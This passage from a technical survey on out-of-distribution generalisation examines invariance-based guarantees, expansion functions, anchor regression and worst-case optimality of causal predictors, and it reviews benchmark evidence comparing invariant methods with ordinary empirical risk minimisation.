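The third condition is easy to meet, since the user chooses the dimension of φ. The first is difficult because it amounts to assuming that invariance in training implies invariance everywhere. The theorems described above prove this in more restricted settings, such as linear models, problems like Colored MNIST, and environments that vary analytically with a parameter. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open when it holds in their more general setting. They also assume an exact solution to the two-level problem, so their theorem doesn't cover IRMv1.

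### Identifying causes from three environments

If the relevant variables are measured, the number of environments need not grow with the number of variables. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify which variables cause which. The causal functions can be nonlinear but must be the same in all three environments. The noise distributions change between environments and can be any with a positive density.

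For two variables, where X1 causes X2, the method works as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the data's density in the base environment, subtract the same quantity for an auxiliary environment, and differentiate with respect to each variable. Part of each density comes from how the causal functions stretch the noise. This part is the same in all environments, so it cancels.
2. For X2, the result is a slope that depends on the causal function, multiplied by a term that depends only on X2's own noise. Dividing the result for one auxiliary environment by the result for the other cancels the slope.
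3. The ratio for X2 now depends only on X2's own noise, so it is independent of X1. The ratio for X1 depends on both noises and is not independent of X2. Testing for independence therefore reveals that X2 is the effect.

The theorem assumes no causal loops, no hidden common causes and no selection of the data by outcome. The map from noise to variables must also be invertible. These assumptions suit a table of measurements better than the pixels of an image. The experiments use synthetic data.

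A user who knows the label's direct causes knows which features to predict from, but the label rule may still vary between environments. The theorem requires the noise of every variable to change between environments. If the label is one of those variables, its noise changes too, so P(Y given its causes) differs between the environments used to identify the causes.

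## From invariance seen in training to invariance on the target

The guarantees for invariant risk minimisation assume that a feature that is stable across the training environments is also stable on the target. Training data can't confirm this, and it is false for the background in the animal photographs, which is almost equally reliable in both training sources but not on the target. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how much more a feature can vary on the target than it did in training.

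### How much the variation may grow

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express this assumption as a function. They assume that all labels are equally common in every environment, and they define two properties of a one-dimensional feature φ, using a distance between distributions such as total variation:

- The variation V(φ) over a set of environments is the largest distance between P(φ given Y = y) in one environment and in another, over all labels y and all pairs of environments in the set.
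- The informativeness of φ measures how well it separates the labels. For each pair of labels, take the distance between P(φ given y) and P(φ given y′) in the environment where it is smallest, then average over the pairs.

The background matches the label 95% of the time in one source and 92% in the other. Its variation over the two sources is therefore 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03, and its informativeness is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. Shape has a variation of 0 and an informativeness of 0.80. Adding the target raises the background's variation to 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and leaves shape's variation at 0.

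An expansion function s limits this growth. It is an increasing function with s(x) ≥ x and s(0) = 0, and s(x) must approach 0 as x does. Ye and colleagues call a problem (s, δ)-learnable if

V(φ) over all environments ≤ s(V(φ) over the training environments)

for every feature whose informativeness in training is at least δ. "All environments" includes every possible target. The threshold δ excludes features that say little about the label, since there is no reason to expect irrelevant noise to stay stable.

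Suppose hospitals differ only in the age of their scanner, and each year of age lowers the probability that a feature matches the label by a fixed amount d, which depends on the feature. The training hospitals have scanners that are one and two years old, and the target's scanner is at most five years old. A feature's variation is then d in training and at most 4d overall, so s(x) = 4x is an expansion function. For example, a feature that matches the label 95% of the time with the one-year-old scanner and 94% with the two-year-old one has a variation of 0.01 in training and at most 0.04 overall.

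This limits the risk of a predictor that uses only φ. With equally common labels, the risk is the average of the expected losses for each label. If the loss is between 0 and 1, each of these changes by at most V(φ) over all environments, so for any training environment

R_t ≤ R_s + s(V(φ) over the training environments).

For the hospital with the one-year-old scanner, this gives 5% + 4% = 9%, which is exactly the error with a five-year-old scanner.

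With s(x) = 4x, the background's variation could grow only from 0.03 to 0.12, so the assumption would exclude the target where that variation reaches 0.85. An expansion function that covers this target needs s(0.03) ≥ 0.85. The bound is then 0.90, which is correct but useless. The two source datasets are the same in both cases, so the user can't determine from them which expansion function applies.

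Some problems have no expansion function. In an example from Ye and colleagues, training images with label 0 always have a red background and those with label 1 always have a blue one, and the colours are reversed everywhere else. Colour then has a variation of 0 in training and 1 overall, which contradicts s(0) = 0. Ye and colleagues add that one can't tell from such data whether the task is to recognise the digits or the colours.

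Learnability in this sense guarantees little. With finitely many features, an expansion function s exists unless some informative feature has exactly zero variation in training and changes elsewhere. The animal photographs are therefore learnable with shape and background as the features, although the background predictor fails. The definition also allows δ to be so high that no feature counts as informative, which makes every problem learnable. A useful guarantee depends on how steep s is and whether it covers the features that the model uses.

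### The upper and lower bounds

A network's representation usually has many coordinates, and checking them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose that, among the cows, two coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In one environment they are always equal, and in another they are always opposite. Each coordinate has zero variation between the environments, yet no pair of values occurs in both. Their sum does differ, since it is always ±2 in one environment and always 0 in the other. Ye and colleagues therefore use V_sup, the largest variation over the training environments of any weighted sum of the coordinates whose squared weights add to 1. Similarly, I_inf is the lowest informativeness of any such sum.

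The theorems bound the difference between a predictor's highest risk over all environments and its highest risk over the training environments. They require the problem to be (s, I_inf)-learnable under total variation distance.

- If the classifier on top of the representation is linear, the difference is at most a constant times s(V_sup), for losses that add up over the classes.
- For any classifier, it is at most a constant times s(V_sup) raised to the power α²/(α + d)². Here d is the number of coordinates, and α describes how quickly the feature densities and their Fourier transforms decay.

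The second proof reconstructs the joint distribution from its one-dimensional projections, as a CT scanner reconstructs a body from X-rays taken at many angles. This weakens the bound in high dimensions. If α = d, the exponent on s(V_sup) is ¼, so s(V_sup) must be 16 times smaller to halve the bound. For Gaussian features with bounded means and variances, α can be much larger than d, which brings the exponent close to 1.

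The condition on I_inf is more demanding than it looks. Suppose there are two labels, and the representation has at least two coordinates and is Gaussian with the same covariance under both labels. A weighted sum of the coordinates whose weight vector is perpendicular to the difference between the class means then has the same distribution under both labels. So I_inf is 0, and the theorem requires an expansion function that covers even features that carry no information about the label.

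The lower bound applies to the 0/1 loss. For any δ > 0 and any expansion function s that has a finite slope above 1 at zero and meets a mild growth condition, Ye and colleagues construct a learnable problem in which, when V_sup is small, the classifier with the lowest training risk has a gap of at least a constant times s(V_sup). Knowing s alone is therefore not enough to guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than s(V_sup). The lower bound uses a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of total variation to measure distance, so the two bounds don't match exactly.

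### An expansion function for real images

Ye and colleagues also looked for an expansion function in Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object pictured in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. They trained thousands of image networks, collected about two million features, and plotted each feature's variation in training against its variation over all four styles. Some uninformative features barely varied in training but varied a lot overall, so no expansion function fitted all the features. An expansion function did fit the features with an informativeness of at least 0.15.

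Plotting this required labelled images from the held-out style, which a user wouldn't have. The curve also covers only these four styles and doesn't guarantee anything about a fifth.

Low variation in training still helped somewhat in choosing between models. Ye and colleagues trained 200 models for each of 12 combinations of training and held-out environments from three benchmarks. For each combination, they selected the model with the highest validation accuracy minus a multiple of its features' average variation. Compared with selecting by validation accuracy alone, this raised average accuracy in the held-out environments by 1.7 points on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), 1.0 on Office-Home and 0.6 on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. The selected model did better in nine combinations, the same in two and worse in one.

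### Features that are stable only across the sources

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, give a separate name to features that look stable in training and then change. They sort the coordinates of a representation into three groups by their distributions P(φ):

- An invariant feature has the same distribution in all sources and all possible targets.
- A spurious invariant feature has the same distribution in all sources but a different one in some target.
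- A variant feature has different distributions in at least two sources.

The paper's example of a spurious invariant feature is colour, in a task where all cats are black and all dogs white in the sources, and the colours are swapped in the target. But if half of the animals are cats, half are black in both the sources and the target. P(colour) is then the same everywhere, so colour is an invariant feature by the paper's definition. An appendix gives a similar example with red squares and blue circles, in which the two shapes are explicitly equally common. According to the appendix, colour meets the definition of a spurious invariant feature because the distribution of colour given shape reverses. However, that is a change in P(φ given Y), and the definition uses P(φ).

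The mistake affects the paper's main theorem, which bounds the target risk by

term 1 + L · (term 2/3 + term 3/3 + term 4/3 + term 5),

where L is a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for the absolute error. The next table gives the terms for a predictor that identifies the animal by its colour. In one case colour is the only feature in the representation. In the other, the representation also contains shape, which determines the label in every environment.

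| Term | What it measures | Colour only | Shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted average of the source risks | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | How far the target's variant features are from the range that the sources cover | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Largest distance between two sources in the variant features | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Change in the spurious invariant features, times the predictor's largest possible response to them | 0 | 0 |
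| 5 | Change in the label rule | 1 | 0 |
| | Bound on the target risk | 1 | 0 |
| | True target risk | 1 | 1 |

If colour is the only feature, term 5 accounts for the whole error, because black means "cat" in the sources and "dog" in the target. Wang and colleagues say this term is typically zero in applications.

If shape is also present, one rule based on shape gives the right label everywhere, so term 5 is zero too. The theorem then implies a target risk of 0 for a predictor that gets every target animal wrong, so it can't be correct as stated. The error in the proof is that it replaces the change in the joint distribution of all features with the separate changes in each feature group's distribution. Shape and colour each have the same distribution in the sources and the target, but no combination of the two occurs in both.

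The theorem still fails when the classes are unequal in size. If 70% of the animals are cats, the share of black animals falls from 70% to 30%, and colour does count as a spurious invariant feature. But the largest change in the frequency of a colour is 0.4, and the predictor's outputs for the two colours sum to at most 2, so term 4 contributes at most 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27. Defining the groups by P(φ given Y), as Ye and colleagues do for variation, would classify colour correctly. A valid bound would also have to compare joint distributions.

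Matching the sources with each other can't remove a feature that is already the same in all of them, so that feature has to vary in the training data. This practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested it with MixStyle, which creates new image styles by mixing the style statistics of images from different environments. On four sets of digits, average target accuracy was 62.3% without MixStyle, 71.9% when they mixed two of the three sources, and 78.1% when they mixed all three. On PACS the figures were 75.1%, 77.0% and 79.3%. On Office-Home the gain was under one percentage point.

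### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) study which conditions are necessary and which are sufficient for a single predictor to have the lowest possible risk in every environment, given only a few training environments. They assume that the causal feature contains everything the input reveals about the label. This assumption fits photographs in which shape always identifies the animal, but not the version where shape is wrong 10% of the time, because there the best source predictor follows the background and the best target predictor doesn't.

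| Condition | Role | Methods that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal values that can produce the same input have the same label probabilities | Assumption | – |
| The training environments together contain every value of the causal feature | Assumption | – |
| The predictor is optimal in every training environment | Necessary | – |
| The representation keeps all the input's information about the invariant feature | Necessary | Ensembles |
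| Optimal in training, and the representation is invariant | Sufficient | Representation matching |
| Optimal in training, and the training environments contain every combination of causal and spurious values | Sufficient | Invariant prediction, such as IRM |
| Optimal in training, and still optimal after every transformation that leaves the invariant feature unchanged | Sufficient | Data augmentation |

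A user with three environments can't verify any of the sufficient conditions. A representation that is stable in those three may change in a fourth. The user can't tell whether the training data contain every spurious value without knowing which values exist elsewhere, or choose safe transformations without knowing what determines the label. Vuong and colleagues point out that changing an image's colours is harmless for many objects but changes the label of a traffic light.

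The user can estimate from labelled data whether a predictor is close to optimal in each training environment. The condition on retained information is harder to check because the invariant feature is unknown, although an invertible representation always satisfies it. A representation only has to keep the information that affects the label's probabilities. For example, one that records an animal's species but not its breed loses information about shape, but is good enough for telling cows from camels.

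Methods that aim for a sufficient condition can violate a necessary one. The earlier argument about label frequencies in source and target also applies to two training environments. If P(φ) is the same at two hospitals but illness is much more common at one, no predictor from φ can have a low error rate at both, even if a predictor from the whole input would make no errors at either. A predictor from the matched φ is then not optimal in training, so it can't be optimal in every environment. In this case the user can detect the errors, because both hospitals supply labels.

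Vuong and colleagues therefore match features only among inputs with the same predicted label probabilities. If the predictor is optimal in every training environment, the label frequencies within such a group are the same in all of those environments, and the conflict disappears. This method averaged 64.6% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 62.6% for DANN, which matches P(φ), and 62.0% for CDANN, which matches P(φ given Y). Vuong and colleagues attribute both methods' weaker results to the conflict over label frequencies, but their theorem concerns P(φ) and doesn't apply to CDANN. They also state that their method beats all baselines on every dataset, but in their results DANN did better on VLCS, at 78.6% to 76.4%.

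Compressing the representation can violate the condition on retained information, which limits the earlier argument for preferring the representation with the least information. When Vuong and colleagues raised the weight of a compression penalty from 1 to 100 on PACS, accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs stayed between 97% and 98%. A network trained on the three richer styles can apparently discard the outlines needed to recognise a sketch.

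### How many training environments, and how different

If environments are random draws from a common pool, stability in training is evidence about the target, and more training environments make that evidence stronger. If the background's correlation with the label reverses in a fifth of all environments, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that it reverses in none of three training environments. Being 95% confident that a given feature's correlation reverses in at most 5% of environments requires 59 training environments without a reversal. More are needed if the feature was chosen from many candidates after seeing the data.

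Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, use this assumption to bound the probability of failure instead of the worst case. For a loss between 0 and M, the probability that the target risk exceeds the average risk over the pool by ε or more is at most

(M / (ε√2)) · √I(φ; environment) + 2L*/ε.

The mutual information I(φ; environment) measures how much the feature reveals about which environment a case comes from, and L* is the lowest average risk of any classifier that uses φ. Dong and colleagues describe L* as the level of label noise, but it also grows when the same feature value goes with different labels in different environments. If a background is equally distributed across environments, the mutual information is zero, so only L* can reflect reversals in which label the background goes with. Computing either term requires data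 from unseen environments. Dong and colleagues use the training environments instead for the mutual information, and argue that this works if the learned model depends little on any one of them.

The differences between the training environments also matter. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that larger shifts among them help even ERM. They tested this on Colored MNIST, where the digit predicts the label 75% of the time and colour matches the label in 10% of target images:

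| Colour matches the label in training | ERM, target accuracy | IRM, target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

The improvement is large, but for ERM the shift between environments can't be the reason, because ERM uses only the pooled data. ERM improves because colour becomes less reliable on average. In the pooled data, colour matches the label 85% of the time in the first row and 70% in the second, so it predicts the label better than the digit does in the first row and worse in the second. Two environments with a match rate of 70% each would have no shift between them, but they would give ERM the same pooled distribution as environments with rates of 90% and 50%.

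The paper's theorems don't settle the matter either. According to them, with enough shift, any estimate is close to the correct labelling rule in most environments. This is false for a predictor that ignores the data and is far from every such rule. The proof mistakenly uses Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the probability of error, as an upper bound.

A better argument for methods that compare environments is that a larger difference between environments is easier to detect. Detecting the difference between match rates of 90% and 80% at three standard errors takes about 225 images per environment, while 90% and 50% takes only about 20. In the terms of Ye and colleagues, colour's variation over all environments is 0.8 in both cases, but its variation in training rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the expansion function has to allow only a doubling instead of an eightfold increase. IRM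 gained more than ERM, as this argument predicts, but the experiment changed the average reliability of colour as well as the difference between environments. Comparing 90% and 50% with 70% and 70% would separate the two effects.

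## Whether a predictor limited to invariant features does better

Most of the guarantees so far compare a predictor's target risk with its own source risk. Even when the two are equal, another predictor may have a lower target risk. The shape predictor is wrong on 10% of photographs in every environment, but if the target resembles the source, the background predictor is wrong on only 5%.

Joint invariance guarantees that a predictor using only φ has the same risk in the source and the target, but that risk may not be the lowest possible. A predictor that uses the whole input can do better unless φ is sufficient in the target. Backgrounds, symptoms and writing styles usually add some information about the label, so the case for leaving them out depends on risk across many possible targets, especially the worst one.

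### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, split the input into columns X_S, for which P(Y given X_S) is the same in every distribution, and the remaining columns X_N. Let f_S be the predictor that outputs the average label given X_S. The possible targets are all distributions that share this P(Y given X_S) and meet a technical condition on densities. Under squared error, no continuous function of the whole input has a lower worst-case risk over these targets than f_S.

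The proof imagines an adversary who makes the other columns useless:

1. Take any predictor f and any environment Q in the set. Build a new environment P with density p(x, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N). This keeps the relation between X_S and the label but makes X_N independent of both.
2. P(Y given X_S) hasn't changed, so the new environment also belongs to the set.
3. In the new environment, hold x_N at any fixed value. Then f is a function of x_S alone, and f_S has the lowest squared error of all such functions. Averaging over x_N gives R_P(f) ≥ R_P(f_S).
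4. The joint distribution of X_S and Y is the same in P and Q, so R_P(f_S) = R_Q(f_S).

So for every environment Q, there is an environment P where f does at least as badly as f_S does in Q. This means the worst-case risk of f can't be lower than that of f_S.

Only step 3 uses squared error, so the argument also works for another loss if f_S is the best predictor from X_S for that loss. The result also requires the label rule given X_S to hold in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can test this on training data.

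In the animal photographs, the adversary picks a target where the background matches the label half the time. The background then carries no information about the label, and no predictor can have an error below 10%. The shape predictor has an error of 10%, while the predictor that does best on the source, which follows the background, has an error of 50%.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of target photographs in which the background matches the label. Shape still matches the label 90% of the time and is independent of the background given the label. The last column of the table shows the lowest error achievable with both features when p is known.

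| Background matches the label (p) | Shape predictor | Best source predictor | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 95% (as in the source) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2% | 10% | 98% | 2% |

The source-optimal predictor has lower error than the shape predictor whenever p exceeds 90%. When p is between 10% and 90%, the shape predictor has the lowest possible error, so it is optimal for each target in that range and not just for the worst one. This result depends on the 0/1 loss. Under squared error, a user who knew p could use the background to improve the predictions at every value of p except 50%.

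A user who expects many targets may care more about the average error. Suppose a share r of targets have a reversed background (p = 10%) and the rest look like the source. The background predictor's average error is then 0.05 + 0.85r, which exceeds the invariant predictor's 10% once r is above 1/17, or about 6%. If reversals are rarer than that, the background predictor is better on average, although its error on each reversed target is 90%.

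Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar average-case result for regression. In a one-variable version of their model, the label is Y = αX + ε, where ε has variance σ², and a second feature Z = γY + η is an effect of the label. The coefficient γ varies between environments. A predictor that gives Z the weight b leaves an error of (1 − bγ)ε from the label noise, plus other terms that can only add to the squared error. If γ has mean 0 and variance v, the squared noise term averages

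(1 + b²v) · σ²,

which is never below σ², the error of the best predictor from X alone. If γ has mean μ instead, the average is [(1 − bμ)² + b²v] · σ², which can be lower than σ². Pooling all the data and using Z then pays if γ is stable enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show that pooling loses once v exceeds a certain polynomial in μ.

### Which targets have to be possible

*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) extends the worst-case argument to learned features. Let h(X) be any feature with label-rule invariance. The paper's "controllability condition" requires the set of environments to include, for each of its members, a modified version in which the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once h(X) is known. If this holds, the best predictor from h(X) has the lowest worst-case risk. The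 independent columns in Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' proof are a special case.

Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would be uninformative. If such studio photographs are among the possible targets, a predictor based on the animal's appearance is optimal in the worst case.

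The result depends on how large the set of targets is. If every possible photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always helps, and a predictor that uses only appearance isn't optimal. If the set includes photographs taken in complete darkness, the relationship between appearance and label is no longer invariant, and the problem has no reasonable solution.

Koyama and Yamaguchi call the condition necessary, but they prove only that it is sufficient, and the animal photographs provide a counterexample to its necessity. Suppose there are two possible targets, with background agreement of 95% and 10%. The condition fails because the background is informative in both. But the risk of any predictor at 50% agreement is a weighted average of its risks in these two targets, with weights of 0.47 and 0.53. No predictor beats shape at 50% agreement, so every predictor does at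 least as badly as shape in one of the two targets. Shape therefore has the lowest worst-case risk even though the condition fails.

If agreement in every possible target lies between 92% and 95%, no such average exists. The background predictor's worst-case error is then 8%, and using shape alone adds two percentage points of error in exchange for protection the user doesn't need.

Several features can have a stable label rule at once. Koyama and Yamaguchi show that the user should choose the one with the highest mutual information with the label, if all the stable features are functions of a single stable feature and some stable feature satisfies the controllability condition.

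### Protection against changes of limited size

A predictor that uses only causes protects against arbitrarily large changes in the other variables. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) points out that such predictors often do poorly when the changes in the target are limited in strength. *Anchor regression* (2018) offers a compromise in which the user chooses how large a change to guard against.

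The method needs an "anchor" variable A in the training data, which drives the differences between environments and which the other variables don't influence. It chooses the linear predictor that minimises

average squared error + λ · average square of the part of the error that A predicts.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) gives the formal guarantee that, under a linear model, the regularised predictor minimises the worst-case squared error over changes in A up to a size set by λ. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0, so its guarantee covers only small changes.

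For example, suppose Y = X1 + ε, where X1 is a stable measurement and ε has variance 1. A scanner records X2 = Y + A, where A is an offset that depends on the machine. In training, the offsets average zero and have a mean square of 1. Any sensible linear predictor has the form X1 + b(X2 − X1), and its error is (1 − b)ε − bA. If the offsets have mean square s, the squared error is therefore

(1 − b)² + b²s.

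The anchor objective is (1 − b)² + (1 + λ)b², which equals the risk on machines with s = 1 + λ. The weight that minimises it is b = 1/(2 + λ).

| Predictor | b | Risk at s = 1 (training) | Risk at s = 9 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (λ = 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| Anchor regression (λ = 8) | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| X1 only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With λ = 8, anchor regression does better than the invariant predictor in training and on machines whose offsets are typically three times larger than those in training. As the offsets grow further, it eventually does worse. Choosing λ requires a guess about the target that can't be checked using the training data.

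### Relearning the unstable features on the target

A user with unlabelled target data may not have to give up the unstable features. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses the predictions from stable features to learn how the unstable ones relate to the label in the target.

The animal photographs show how this is possible. Let p be the share of target photographs in which the background matches the label. If shape still matches the label 90% of the time, and shape and background are independent given the label, the two agree on a share 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p of the target photographs. If the user counts 11.6% agreement, p is 2%, and predicting the opposite of what the background indicates reduces the error from 10% to 2%. With the 18% agreement of the original target, p is 10%. Using the background then can't reduce the error rate, but it can improve the predicted probabilities,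 lowering half the average squared error from 0.18 to 0.11. These calculations assume that shape has stayed reliable, which the unlabelled photographs don't establish.

Having some labelled target data makes the problem easier. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat the unstable features as missing in the source, pool the source with the labelled target data, and fill in the missing values with an iterative likelihood method. They give no guarantee for this method. It performed well in one set of simulations with six features, but those simulations used 36,000 training examples and 50,000 unlabelled target examples.

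*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many target labels are enough to choose between candidate feature sets. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new patient population. Using only the causes of the disease is safe, but if one symptom also has a stable relation to the disease, including it would lower the model's expected loss. The user trains one model with the symptom and one without it on the source, then compares them on n labelled target patients.

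For linear regression with enough source data and a limited change in P(X), an aggregation method can match the best candidate if the other candidates' target risks are higher by at least the order of log(number of candidates)/n, where n is the number of labelled target examples. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do this reliably when the difference is smaller, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. Simple cross-validation may need a difference of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, 400 labelled patients are enough to detect a difference of about 0.0025 with the aggregation method and 0.05 with cross-validation. Kostin and colleagues also show that larger changes in the causal mechanisms produce larger differences between the candidates, so causal knowledge helps most when the target is very different from the source.

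### A test with deliberately changed targets

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested their method on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. The data include 160 samples of unmodified yeast and 1,479 samples each with one gene deleted. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of ten others, and tested the predictions on a deletion absent from the training data.

In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the gene to be predicted. Pooling all the data and using all ten genes worked well, since a cause remains a good predictor after someone changes it. In another 269 problems, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the gene to be predicted but was not a cause of it. Pooling did badly there, and predicting the average did comparatively well. The method that searched for a stable subset gave reasonable predictions in both groups and, in the second, made fewer severe errors than pooling.

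The target in the gene experiment was close to one an adversary would choose, because the experimenters changed the gene that a naive predictor relied on. On a standard dataset about schools, the same method did about as well as pooling. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suspect that the schools were too similar for invariance to matter.

### Ordinary training on standard benchmarks

Results on benchmarks with less drastic shifts have mostly favoured ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test suite with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and selection rules, which made their results hard to compare. When all the methods were tested under the same conditions, carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised ones across the datasets.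 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because in practice the user has no target labels to choose them with.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists similar results from later comparisons on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, and in federated learning, where the data stay with their owners. It also cites a 2022 study of ten datasets by Sagawa and colleagues, in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ERM baselines.

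Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ERM often does better. The available sources may not be enough to identify the invariant features, and even the right invariant features may be weak predictors in a particular target. More sources could solve the first problem but not the second.

### Do causal features generalise better?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt avoided the identification problem by choosing the features themselves. They used published research to group the features in 16 tabular classification tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains. In the diabetes task, for instance, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity as only "arguably causal" because insulin treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal"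 because diabetes raises the risk of it.

They trained 42,000 models on different groups of features and selected among them by accuracy on held-out source data. Methods that compare training environments need at least two, so they could run those on only eight tasks.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest accuracy in both source and target, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
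| Accuracy fell significantly less from source to target with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features often predicted little more than the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised target accuracy | 5 of 5 |
| IRM and related methods did no better than standard models with arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |
| Invariant causal prediction returned at least one feature | 1 of 6 |

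Part of the accuracy gap comes from discarding information. Nastl and Hardt classed as causal only four of the 23 features in the income task and five of the 7,491 in the hospital mortality task. A model limited to those five will probably be weak in any hospital. The fall in accuracy from source to target is more troubling for the causal approach, because a stable predictor should at least keep the accuracy it has. The causal features clearly reduced this fall only in the hospital mortality task, where the model did so by predicting the most common label.

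The findings held in a further 468,000 models, trained to test the effect of misclassifying a feature and of using random subsets. The exception was the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Removing the feature for the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the target, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but can fail if they also depend on the label. For example, the source and target animal photographs are positive reweightings of each other, since every combination of shape, background and label occurs in both, but their best classifiers differ. The explanation therefore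 amounts to assuming that P(Y given X), or at least the most likely label given X, stays the same across domains.

### Causal is not the same as stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three of these tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal were among those whose relation to the label changed most between domains. In the income task, this relation changed a lot for place of birth and race. For many non-causal features the relation barely changed, so the all-feature models could use stable information that the causal models lacked.

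Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the causal classification of the features was wrong or that unmeasured variables affect both the features and the label. In theory, the label rule is stable given all the direct causes, but a survey rarely measures all of them. So the experiment tests whether features that experts consider causal predict well in new domains, not whether features with a stable label rule do.

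They also ran a simulation with

Y = ax + s · (b·r) + noise,

where x is the stable feature, r is a list of other features and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the target, using all features was better. With s = −1, using x alone was better. (They call r non-causal, although the equation treats it as a cause.)

If the features in r are independent of each other and of x and have variance 1, the equation gives a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²‖b‖² with all features and 1 + s²‖b‖² with x alone. Using x alone therefore gives a lower error only when s is below ½, meaning that the other features have lost more than half of their effect. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features have the best target accuracy only after a strong shift.

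### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

The results on standard datasets could mean that spurious features do little harm in practice, or that the datasets don't contain the shifts in which they do. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation. Across many benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the pattern.

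The break-even point explains the connection. Take a group of models that follow the background on a randomly chosen share m of the photographs and the shape on the rest. Their accuracy is

0.90 + 0.05m in the source, and 0.90 + (p − 0.90)m in the target.

As m increases, source accuracy rises, while target accuracy rises if p is above 90% and falls if p is below 90%. So if these models show accuracy on the line in a benchmark, following the background helps there, and ERM will do better than a predictor limited to invariant features.

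This reasoning applies only if the models differ in how much they use the background. If they all use the shape and differ only in how well they recognise it, target accuracy rises with source accuracy even when the background is reversed. A negative correlation between source and target accuracy can also have other causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

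An overall score can also hide harmful shifts. Suppose half of a target's photographs come from places where the background matches the label 99% of the time, and half from places where it matches 85% of the time. The background predictor's overall error is 8%, compared with 10% for the shape predictor, but its error on the second half is 15%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They found some in which models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy, and a few of these subsets contain more than half of the target data. Because the method searches for this pattern, it would find some such subsets by chance. The stronger evidence is that the examples in a subset have recognisable content in common.

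*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes the same problem with averages on Colored MNIST, where the standard methods do badly only in the environment with the reversed correlation. Adding a fourth environment with colour matching in the usual direction left the worst result far below the typical one. The gap was much smaller when the added environment had the reversed correlation instead, because the standard methods could cope with a reversal once the training data contained one.

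*OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, where environments contain different features, from correlation shift, where the relation between a feature and the label changes. DomainBed's other datasets mostly involve diversity shift. For example, moving from photographs to sketches mainly changes which features are present. The worst-case theorem concerns correlation shift, so failure to beat ERM on sketches is weak evidence against a method.

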